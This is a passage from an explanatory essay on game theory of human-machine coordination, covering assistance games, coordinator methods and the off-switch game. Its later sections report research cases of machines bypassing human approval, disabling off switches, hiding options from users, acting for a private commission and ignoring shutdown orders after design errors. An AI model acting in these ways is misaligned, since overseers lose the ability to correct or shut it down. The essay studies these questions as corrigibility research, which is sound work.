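The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* calls a fact *mutual knowledge* if everyone in a group knows it. For example, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late, without knowing that the others know. *Common knowledge* also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows, that everyone knows this too, and so on without end. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that players with many of these layers of knowledge can still behave very differently from players with common knowledge.

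Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe two generals who must decide whether to attack. Here a human and a machine replace the generals, and numbers replace the paper's symbols. Conditions for a joint project are good with probability 0.8, and only the human can see whether they are. If both players act in good conditions, each gains 1. A player who acts alone, or in bad conditions, loses 3, and a player who does not act gets 0. When conditions are good, the human's computer sends the machine a message. The machine and the computer then automatically confirm every message they receive, until one is lost. Each message is lost with probability 0.1.

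If the machine receives nothing, the probability that conditions are bad is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1),

or about 0.71, so it does not act. Now suppose that the human's computer has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. The probability that the message got lost is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53, and in that case the machine will not act. The most she can expect from acting is 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 3, or about −1.1, so she does not act either. But then a machine that has received one message and no reply to its confirmation has the same reason to hold back, because the likeliest explanation is that she never got the confirmation. The argument repeats for every later message, so neither player ever acts, however many messages arrive.

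Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that this conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. But it depends on a difference in goals, because a player who acts alone loses 3 while the other loses nothing. Morris and Shin consider what happens if both lose 3 whenever only one of them acts in good conditions. Without a confirmation, the human still expects about −1.1 from acting. If she does nothing, she expects about −1.4, because there is a 0.47 chance that the machine got the message and acts alone. She therefore acts, and the two succeed in 90% of the cases in which conditions are good. However, neither player ever acting is also an equilibrium, so a shared goal still leaves them with the problem of the two exits.

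With the original payoffs, the players could also avoid gaining nothing by committing in advance. If the human had to act whenever conditions were good, and the machine had to act whenever it received a message, the human would gain 0.48 on average and the machine 0.72.

Switching off the confirmations also works. If the human's computer sends one message and the machine cannot reply, the human believes with probability 0.9 that the message arrived. Her expected payoff from acting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so she acts, and the machine acts when it gets the message. The automatic confirmations caused the problem, because a missing confirmation gave her a reason for doubt that she would not otherwise have had.

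Morris and Shin measure how close players are to common knowledge with *common p-belief*. Each player must believe the fact with probability at least p, believe with probability at least p that the other does too, and so on. When one message arrives and no replies are possible, the players have common 0.9-belief that conditions are good. With the chain of confirmations, they never have even common 0.5-belief. The distinction matters in practice if *Contra Common Knowledge*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is right that full common knowledge never occurs in the real world.

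A high p is enough for a choice between acting and not acting, but may not be enough for choices that vary by degrees. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two friends meet on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both want to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather. One can see the weather there, while the other has a forecast that is nearly always right. Each picks a point slightly nearer the middle in case the forecast is wrong, which gives the other a reason to move further, until both go to the same place whatever the weather. Here too their goals differ slightly. Each gains when the other moves towards the bar on a dry day, but neither counts the other's gain when choosing where to go. If they did, they could follow a forecast that was reliable enough.

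*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) cites experiments with close variants of the electronic mail game in which many participants acted after a limited number of messages, contrary to the theory's prediction that they would never act. That prediction assumes common knowledge that both players are rational. Lederman proves that, without this assumption, rational players can act after finitely many messages. A general who has received several messages may reasonably think that any sensible person would attack by now, and so attack too. A machine that assumes common knowledge of rationality could therefore wait indefinitely, even if its human partner is ready to act after the second message. It would do better to predict her actions from how people behave.

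### When goals are opposed

In a zero-sum game, the two sides would still disagree if nothing were hidden. Suppose that the two-route taxi gains whatever its passengers lose, and that they cannot override it. Lower scores are better for passengers. Relaxed passengers score 34 on the volatile route and 36 on the steady one, while cautious passengers score 50 and 40. If 80% are relaxed and the machine cannot tell the two types apart, it takes the volatile route, where the average score is 37.2 instead of 36.8. If it learns each passenger's type, it moves the relaxed ones off the route they prefer and onto the steady one, leaves the cautious ones where they are, and raises the average to 38.8. A contract would not help, because a cautious passenger would gain 10 from the steady route but the machine would lose 10, so no payment could leave both better off.

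## How is the game solved when the goal is shared?

When two players receive the same payoff, some pair of strategies gives them the highest average payoff. That pair is always an equilibrium, because neither player can do better by switching when the shared payoff is already at its highest. Other equilibria can have lower payoffs. The two drivers who toss coins to choose a side of the road are in equilibrium, but they crash half the time.

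This makes it unreliable to search for the best pair of strategies by improving one at a time. A designer could fix the machine's strategy and find the human's best response, then fix the human's strategy and improve the machine's, repeating until neither changes. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call the result *person-by-person optimal* and point out that it is generally not the best pair. Their method finds the best pair by giving the whole problem to one imagined planner, the *coordinator*.

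### The coordinator

The coordinator sees exactly the information that both players have. Because the right action may depend on a fact only one player knows, the coordinator gives each player a rule, called a *prescription*, rather than a single action. The rule assigns an action to every private fact the player might hold. The players make no decisions beyond applying their rules.

In the taxi with two routes, both players see which route the car takes, but only the passenger knows whether she is relaxed or cautious. On the volatile route, the coordinator might give her the rule "override if you are cautious, otherwise do nothing". The machine has no private facts, so its rule is a single action.

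After each step, the coordinator uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the private facts. This requires the probability that each type of passenger would have acted as she did, which the coordinator knows because it wrote the rule she follows. Under the rule above, it can conclude from her silence that she is relaxed, but it would learn nothing from her silence if the rule told both types to do nothing. The choice of rule therefore also determines how much the coordinator will learn, and it can weigh a worse immediate result against the value of knowing her type later.

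The remaining problem has a single decision-maker, the coordinator, who acts repeatedly in a situation it can only partly see. Planning researchers call this a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. The usual method works backwards. It finds the best rules for the last step under every belief the coordinator might hold, uses those to find the best rules for the step before, and so on.

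The players do not need a real coordinator, because the coordinator uses only facts that both of them have. Each player can do the coordinator's calculation privately, arrive at the same pair of rules and apply their own rule. Conversely, any pair of strategies can be rewritten as a series of rules from a coordinator, with the same result. Nayyar and colleagues prove both directions, so the coordinator's best result equals the best the two players could achieve.

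They also give a small example of how much work this saves. In taxi terms, suppose both players see whether it is rush hour, but only the passenger knows whether she is in a hurry and only the machine knows whether the motorway is clear. Each player has two possible actions and can face four combinations of facts, so each has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees only whether it is rush hour. In each case, it can choose from four rules for each player, so it has 16 pairs to compare, or 32 across both cases.

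### Why assistance games are easier than other team problems

In many team problems, each player keeps collecting private observations, and the coordinator has to allow for every history that each player might have seen. If two players each privately receive one of two signals at every step, after 20 steps there are about a million possible histories for each player and about a trillion pairs. Computer scientists call these problems decentralised POMDPs. They are NEXP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems whose answers a computer can check in exponential time. General algorithms need doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

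In an assistance game, the only private information is the human's goal θ, which she learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to show that the coordinator's problem has only |S|·|Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of states of the world and |Θ| is the number of goals she might have. With 100 states and 10 goals, there are 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. So the machine does not have to remember the history of play, because in at least one best pair of strategies it considers only the current state and its belief about θ, while the human considers those and θ itself.

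Part of the difficulty moves from the number of states to the number of choices the coordinator has. A rule for the human assigns an action to every goal, so with 5 actions and 10 goals there are 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly 10 million, and each further goal multiplies the number by five. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing the best solution. Because the human has full information, a planner can find her best action for each goal separately, for any given machine plan. This takes 50 evaluations instead of nearly 10 million. The change also removes the need to assume that she is perfectly rational.

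Even so, the planner has to find good actions for a continuous range of beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac judged in 2026 that this is still too slow for a robot to do while working with someone. Their method covers games, such as block-building, in which the human can reveal any goal without giving up anything. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

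### Teaching with paperclips and staples

The paperclips and staples game is outside that easy class because the human sometimes has to give up some of her payoff to teach the machine, but it is still small enough to solve by hand. Her payoff is linear in θ, the value of a paperclip to her, so the machine needs only the average θ in its belief to choose well.

The coordinator has to decide which values of θ call for one of each. Suppose she makes two staples if θ is below a, two paperclips if it is above 1 − a, and one of each in between. The machine answers with 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Averaged over all values of θ, their total payoff is

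51 + 82a − 92a².

This is highest at a = 41/92, so the coordinator's plan is the teaching equilibrium described earlier. A person working as though alone would use a = 1/2. The table compares these two plans with two others:

| Plan | Average total payoff |
|---|---|
| The machine knows θ | 69.278 |
| The coordinator's plan, with teaching | 69.272 |
| She acts as though alone and the machine infers θ | 69.000 |
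| The code is reversed: two paperclips mean "make staples" | 68.284 |

Teaching removes about 98% of the loss from hidden information, although that loss was only 0.4% of the total. The reversed code is also an equilibrium, because if the machine interprets paperclips as a request for staples, a human who wants staples does best to make paperclips. A search that starts there and alternates best responses would stay there, even though the players would do better if the human ignored the machine and it took her actions literally.

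### The navigation experiment of 2016

For larger games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an approximation and tested it in simulation. A human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot inferred what she valued. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The grid had either 3 or 10 landmarks, and a square's value depended on how close it was to them, with θ giving the weight of each landmark.

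An "expert" demonstrator collected as much reward as possible during the lesson. An "instructive" one chose a path that balanced reward against how well the places along it represented her overall preferences. In the paper's illustration, which has two good areas, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas.

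Across 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of θ, with either number of landmarks. The robot also learned best when it expected her to be good at the task but not perfect. It could learn nothing from her path if it assumed that she acted at random, and many different preferences would have produced the same path if it assumed that she acted perfectly.

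No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot used. The result supports the theoretical claim that an expert demonstration is not the best lesson, but it cannot show that people would teach this way.

### How far had the solutions scaled by 2026?

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work solved games with fewer than 20. The game is a version of Minecraft in which the human has a blueprint of a house that the machine cannot see. Both can place and break blocks, and together they gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one.

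With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the machine learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next action from what has happened so far, and a search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

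AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house when helping a simulated human, who needed 179 actions instead of 245. With an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, the simulated human still needed 241. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an experienced human player. When a participant broke a block that AssistanceZero had wrongly placed, the assistant often removed similar mistakes by itself.

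Laidlaw and colleagues, however, solved only half of the coordinator's problem. They fixed a model of the human, built partly from 18 recorded sessions with five people, and found a good response to it, which is a single step of the person-by-person search. Because the simulated human never revises her strategy to suit the machine, the solution cannot contain the kind of teaching found in the paperclip game unless the recorded players already taught that way.

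*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to assistants based on language models, where a goal can be anything a user might describe in words. Exact planning is infeasible, so the assistant keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user means. Before asking a question, it predicts how the user would answer if each guess were right and estimates how much better it could act with that answer. It asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble.

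In a test with household cooking tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, where users could correct a wrong answer, this assistant asked less and relied on the corrections, while the alternatives asked more. This assistant looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question whose main use is to prepare for another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

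These systems work well on particular tasks but aren't guaranteed to be close to the best pair of strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives a guarantee for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the human has a preference, which may be new, and acts. The machine then responds, and both see the payoff. Even with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies.

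The paper treats the machine's strategy as a menu, which avoids searching through every possible pair of strategies. Once the machine has fixed a response to each human action, the human can pick the action and response that best suit her preference that day. Adding an item helps less when the menu is already good, and fast approximation methods exist for problems with this property. Algorithms based on these methods guarantee that, in the long run, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

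No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The limit applies even when a single coordinator chooses both players' strategies, so it does not arise because the players choose separately. It is a worst-case limit, and many actual games may be much easier.

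### The 2017 theorem and its gap

The players in the taxi model score uncertain costs with risk measures, where assistance games use averages. Capponi and colleagues give their coordinator the job of choosing a strategy for the machine and one for each type of human so as to minimise

ρM(ρH(σH, σM; θ)).

The method scores each type of passenger and combines these scores with the machine's risk measure. According to the paper's theorem, any solution to the resulting planning problem is an equilibrium of the game. If the theorem holds, a designer could solve this one problem and be sure that no type of passenger would want to depart from the plan.

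The machine's half of the proof is immediate, because the coordinator minimises the machine's own combined score. The human's half is by contradiction. If some type could lower her score by acting differently, the coordinator could give that type the better rule and change nothing else. One score on the list would fall and the others would stay the same. By *monotonicity*, one of the paper's conditions on risk measures, the combined score would fall too, so the original plan would not have been a solution.

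That last step does not follow, because monotonicity, as the paper defines it, means only that raising the costs on the list cannot lower the combined score. The score can stay the same. For a machine that minimises the worst case, which satisfies all the paper's conditions, it stays the same whenever the type who improves is not the worst off.

The taxi provides a counterexample. Overriding costs 5, and a worst-case machine takes the steady route:

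| Rule for a relaxed passenger on the steady route | Relaxed passenger's score | Cautious passenger's score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Override | 39 | 40 | 40 |

The volatile route has a worst case of at least 45, so both rows solve the coordinator's problem. But the solution with the override rule requires a relaxed passenger to give up 5 for a route that is only 2 better for her. She would rather do nothing, so that solution is not an equilibrium. If the machine relied on it over several trips, it would treat her silence as proof that she was cautious and keep giving her the steady route.

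A weaker version of the theorem still holds: at least one solution is an equilibrium, provided that each type has a best response. If every type switches from a given solution to her best response to the machine's strategy, no score rises, so by monotonicity the combined score does not rise either. It cannot fall, because it was already as low as possible. The new plan is therefore also a solution, and no type can lower her score by departing from it. The original theorem holds if any improvement for any type lowers the combined score, as it does for a machine that minimises the average and gives every type a positive probability.

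Monotonicity itself is essential. Suppose the two types are equally likely and the machine adds the variance of the scores across types to their average. If the relaxed passenger does nothing, the combined score is 38 + 4 = 42. If she overrides, it is 39.5 + 0.25 = 39.75. The coordinator strictly prefers her to waste her effort because this brings the two scores closer together, and its only solution is not an equilibrium. The paper's conditions exclude this machine, but a designer who used the familiar mean-plus-variance formula for both players would have this problem. The formula is harmless as the human's measure because the argument needs only the machine's measure to be monotone.

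### Risks that do not add up over time

The game is also harder to solve with risk measures than with averages. The average cost of a journey is the sum of the average costs of its parts, so a planner can work backwards one part at a time. Variances don't generally add up in this way. If two stretches of road each have a variance of 100, the journey has a variance of 200 when the delays are independent, but 400 when a jam on one always comes with an equal jam on the other. For a cautious passenger with θ = 0.05, the scores in these two cases differ by 10.

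Capponi and colleagues acknowledge that many common risk measures have this defect, and that their coordinator's problem then loses the Markov property. The best action may depend on the costs so far as well as on the current state and belief. They also note that their equilibrium compares complete plans at the start of the game, so it does not ensure that each player will still want to follow the plan halfway through. They leave a method that would ensure this to future work.

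### Agreeing on the plan

A coordinator's plan also works only if both players follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming a human to follow a set policy is infeasible, though they suggest that the solution could help train people to be better teachers. A human who has not seen the plan may use a different code from the machine's. In the paperclip game, even a sensible code does damage if only one player uses it.

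*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows that if the players agree on a codebook that translates sequences of human actions into strategies for the machine, their total shortfall from the 63% benchmark over T rounds grows roughly like the square root of T. Without a codebook, the shortfall under the paper's algorithms grows roughly like T to the power of 3/4. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall would be 1,000 with a codebook and about 32,000 without one. Whether players without a codebook can achieve the square-root rate is an open question.

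In the algorithms without a codebook, the human computes a good joint plan and changes it rarely, while the machine adapts quickly to whatever she is doing. The human has to run a demanding optimisation, but the machine needs to know little more than its own actions and the payoffs it observes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method requires less. Both players start from the same picture of how a person would act alone and reason from there, so a block at the side comes to mean shape A without discussion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this to a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. The method still requires the human and the machine to start with the same picture and carry the reasoning equally far.

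## Does a shared goal make the machine defer?

In the taxi game, the passenger could always override the machine. A more capable machine might be able to prevent this, for example by disabling its off switch. It could have a reason to do so even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for instance, cannot do so if somebody turns it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that shares the human's goal would leave its off switch working.

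Their game has one round. The machine is considering an action worth u to both players. The human knows u, but the machine doesn't. It can act at once, which bypasses her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also *defer*: it proposes the action and waits, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If she is rational, she allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting yields the larger of u and 0. This is at least as good as u and at least as good as 0, whatever u turns out to be, so the same is true on average:

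E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

E stands for the average over the machine's beliefs about u. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the machine can do without her.

Suppose that u is +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4:

| Machine's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 |

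Waiting is better than acting by 2, because it avoids a harm of 5 that would otherwise occur 40% of the time. If the machine were 99% sure the action was good, waiting would still be better by 0.05. The advantage disappears only if the machine is certain whether the action is good or bad.

The machine benefits from waiting only if the human's choice depends on u. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the machine would do better to disable the switch.

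Making the machine more uncertain about what the human wants strengthens its incentive to wait, but can lower the average payoff. The human can only accept or refuse what the machine proposes, and a machine with little idea of what she wants will propose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the average payoff is highest when the machine is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Uncertainty beyond that lowers the payoff more when the machine has more actions to choose from.

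### When the human makes mistakes

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that deference also depends on how well the human chooses. Suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 5 × ε = 2.4 − 4.4ε,

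which is better than acting if ε is below about 0.45. The machine should defer even to someone who chooses only slightly better than a coin toss, because it is so unsure itself.

The more confident a machine is in its planned action, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate in a human's answers before it acts without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting for a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. But the answer may be misleading, because the assistant may mishear the user, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without asking.

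Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem that free information cannot make a single decision-maker worse off on average. Neth points out that deferring differs from receiving information because it also removes the assistant's option to book after hearing a "no". If 2% of answers are misleading, a "no" raises the probability that the user dislikes the hotel from 10% to about 84%, but booking is still worth about 2.8 on average because the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses. An assistant that was free to choose after hearing her answer would have no reason to avoid asking, but it would book the hotel regardless of her answer.

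Repeated play can also weaken deference. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a machine with two possible actions and 100 rounds to play. If it proposes the first action and the human tells it to switch off, it learns this action is bad. But the second may be good, and 99 rounds remain to try it, so the machine stays on. The problem disappears if the human can also answer, "don't do that, but stay on". An order to switch off then means she doesn't want the other action either. The paper adds that if answering each question takes her time, even a helpful machine will sometimes act without asking.

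### When the machine also has private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption while keeping the shared payoff and the rational human. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files and the machine has obtained code to do it. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following to both players:

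| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. A human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. With version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The players do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human's decision only when the code is modern. Running legacy code then yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Modern code yields 5 when the human has version 2.0 and agrees, and 0 when she has version 1.0 and refuses, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So the best plan for two players with the same goal requires the machine to bypass a rational human half the time, even though they lose 1 when it does so and she has version 2.0.

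This works partly because she can learn from the machine's waiting. If it waits only when the code is modern, she knows she is being asked about modern code, but if it always waits, she learns nothing. It would be even better if the machine could tell her which code it had, because she could then make every decision with full information, and the average payoff would be 2.

When one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make the decision. There is a best plan in which the machine always defers to the human if the human is better informed, and one in which it never defers if the machine is better informed. The better-informed player doesn't need to know everything about the situation.

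Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In another example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to wait with both types of code. She agrees if the digit is 2 and refuses if it is 1, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the machine to run type A without asking and wait only with type B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, so the players avoid the loss of 5 and get every other payoff in the table, for an average of 4/3.

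If the machine waited every time, she would also benefit from seeing the whole version number, but the average would be only 7/6. She would refuse all code on version 1.0 because she couldn't tell the harmless type A from the disastrous type B. When the machine waits only with type B, she can tell which type she has.

Limiting what the machine can tell the human can have a similar effect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that, in some games, adding one message to the set the machine can choose from changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the machine has enough messages to describe everything it has observed, always waiting is again among the best plans.

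These examples are constructed, and the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. According to the paper, a machine that bypasses people can be worrying even when doing so maximises the shared payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about.

### When a helpful machine limits what the human sees

A machine that shares the human's goal may also have reasons to hide information from her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) say that a machine *interferes with observations* if it takes an action that shows the human less than another action with otherwise identical effects. They identify three reasons for a helpful machine to do this.

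One reason for a machine to hide information from a human whose goal it shares is to pass on something only the machine knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of available versions of a program. The machine knows which of them will work with her other software, but it can't send her a message and can only remove entries from the list. Its best plan is to remove the versions that won't work, so that she can choose any version she sees.

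Removing an entry, taken alone, gives her less information, but if she knows that the machine removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan without interference if interference is judged by the machine's whole strategy, which the human is assumed to know, and not by each action separately. They also prove that, even when each action is judged separately, the machine does not need to hide anything if it has no private information or can send her unlimited free messages. Both results assume that she responds optimally to the machine's strategy. In practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

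The second reason is to learn her preferences. If she always picks the option she likes best at that moment, a choice between two similar options may reveal little. A machine could disguise one of them as something different to see which she picks, and use what it learns in later decisions. It would not need to do this if she could tell it her preferences.

The third is to prevent mistakes. In one example, a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The machine can show her a manual with the exact values or a summary that says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the better one is worth only 1. With the summary, she treats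 the better one as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, and picks the wrong setting only 2% of the time. The average payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, in which the human and the machine each knew different things about the products' quality. When the machine had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. When it had more, hiding more products raised the payoff, but only up to a point, because the human couldn't use what she knew about a hidden product. If she chose almost at random, the machine did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her.

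### When the machine has something to gain

Now suppose the goals differ slightly. A robo-advisor must decide whether to buy a fund that is worth u to its client, and the company that runs the robo-advisor earns a commission if it buys. The robo-advisor's payoff is u + k if it buys the fund and 0 otherwise, where k is the value of the commission. The client knows u and, if asked, approves only when u is positive.

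If the machine doesn't know u, waiting and acting differ only in the bad cases, where u is negative. Acting earns u + k in those cases and waiting earns 0. Waiting is therefore better if u + k is negative on average in the bad cases, which means that

k < the average harm in the bad cases.

With the numbers from the start of the section, waiting is worth 0.6(4 + k) and acting is worth 0.4 + k, so the machine waits if k is less than 5. A machine with a moderate interest of its own still defers, as long as it doesn't know whether the fund is good for the client.

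The limit depends on how bad the bad cases are, regardless of how common they are. If a loss of 5 had a probability of only 1%, the limit would still be 5. But the machine would then gain very little by waiting, so even a small chance of human error could make it act. In the original example, if the client makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the limit falls from 5 to about 3.7.

A machine that knows u has no reason to ask the client. It wants to buy whenever u + k is positive, which means whenever u is greater than −k. If u is positive, the client agrees. If u is below −k, neither wants the purchase. But if u is between −k and 0, which can happen however small k is, the machine buys a fund that she would have refused.

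To compare the two machines, suppose that the loss is sometimes small and sometimes large. The fund is worth +4 with probability 0.6, −1 with probability 0.2 and −9 with probability 0.2, so the average harm in the bad cases is still 5. The client's average payoff is:

| Machine's private benefit | Machine does not know u | Machine knows u |
|---|---|---|
| **k = 0** | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| **k = 3** | 2.4 | 2.2 |
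| **k = 6** | 0.4 | 2.2 |

When k is 3, the client is better off with an ignorant machine, which always asks her, than with an informed one, which buys the fund that loses her 1. When k is 6, the ignorant machine stops asking and buys every time, while the informed one still avoids the loss of 9. So keeping a machine ignorant makes it safer only if its private interest is small compared with the harm it could do.

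### Carey's objection

A machine can also have the wrong goal by accident. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that shared uncertain goals do not make a machine reliably *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and the same mistake may stop the machine from obeying the switch.

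In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 to the human if her type θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with equal probability. A safe plan is worth 1. Only she knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that leads the machine to score the risky plan at +54 when θ is 1. The machine then prefers the risky plan for both values of θ, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the average payoff. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

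A wrong prior can do similar damage. In the example with payoffs of +4 and −5, suppose the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. With the correct probability of 0.6 that the action is good, the machine should wait, which is worth 1.96 on average. A machine that starts with a probability of 0.95 calculates that acting is worth 3.55 and waiting only about 3.40, so it acts, and the true average payoff is 0.4. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the machine's beliefs are correct. Neth makes the related criticism that uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from writing down the right reward function, but once humans can send misleading signals, designers have to write down the right prior instead.

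Carey found that it helps to program the machine to obey shutdown orders whatever it believes. The human can then ask for the safe plan and order a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. This earns 0.9 on average. However, a faulty machine may find a way to keep the human from using the shutdown button. Rewarding the machine heavily for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a machine without the fault would shut down too and do nothing useful. A reward that makes the machine indifferent once it reaches the button doesn't solve it either, because the machine might gain slightly by avoiding the button or using the button's parts for something else.

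In a comment on the post with Freedman, Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that to his knowledge the researchers who developed assistance games never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves errors in the machine's model to future work. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't answer Carey's practical point that an emergency switch should depend on as few other parts as possible. Gleave also accepts that some methods are more fragile than others. If a machine is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may treat her request for chocolate as a sign of bias.

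Another response is to have the machine check its own model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a machine obeys too little if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features, so it advises designers to err on the side of too many features. It also proposes that the machine follow orders at first, test how well its model predicts them, and keep obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey objects that the test may have the same flaw as the model. A machine that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one could predict the human's orders perfectly and still carry out the bad action every time.

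In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell also said that how much a machine should defer depends on how well its designers have done their work. If they have probably identified everything relevant to a decision, as with a self-driving car, the machine should weigh the human's orders against its own evidence. If they may have missed something, it should obey for a long initial period. Hadfield-Menell added that a machine that has correctly learned everything about the human's preferences doesn't need an off switch. However, a machine with a faulty model can become just as certain about those preferences.

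Carey's own proposal is a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, and that the machine has no incentive to remove. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead makes deference a goal in itself. The machine has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing its task. Nayebi proves that such a machine is corrigible in one round of the partially observable off-switch game. Putting deference first can lower the payoff, since a machine that always waits in the file-deletion game earns 1 instead of 7/4. But if it can also truthfully tell the human which code it has, she can decide with full information, and they earn 2.

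## What changes when the machine is an opponent?

A human may also face a machine that works for somebody else. Suppose an investor has learned something about a company and trades all day with a program that sets prices for a bank. Whatever she gains on a trade, the bank loses. As before, she has private information and the machine tries to infer it from her actions, but now she does not want it to succeed.

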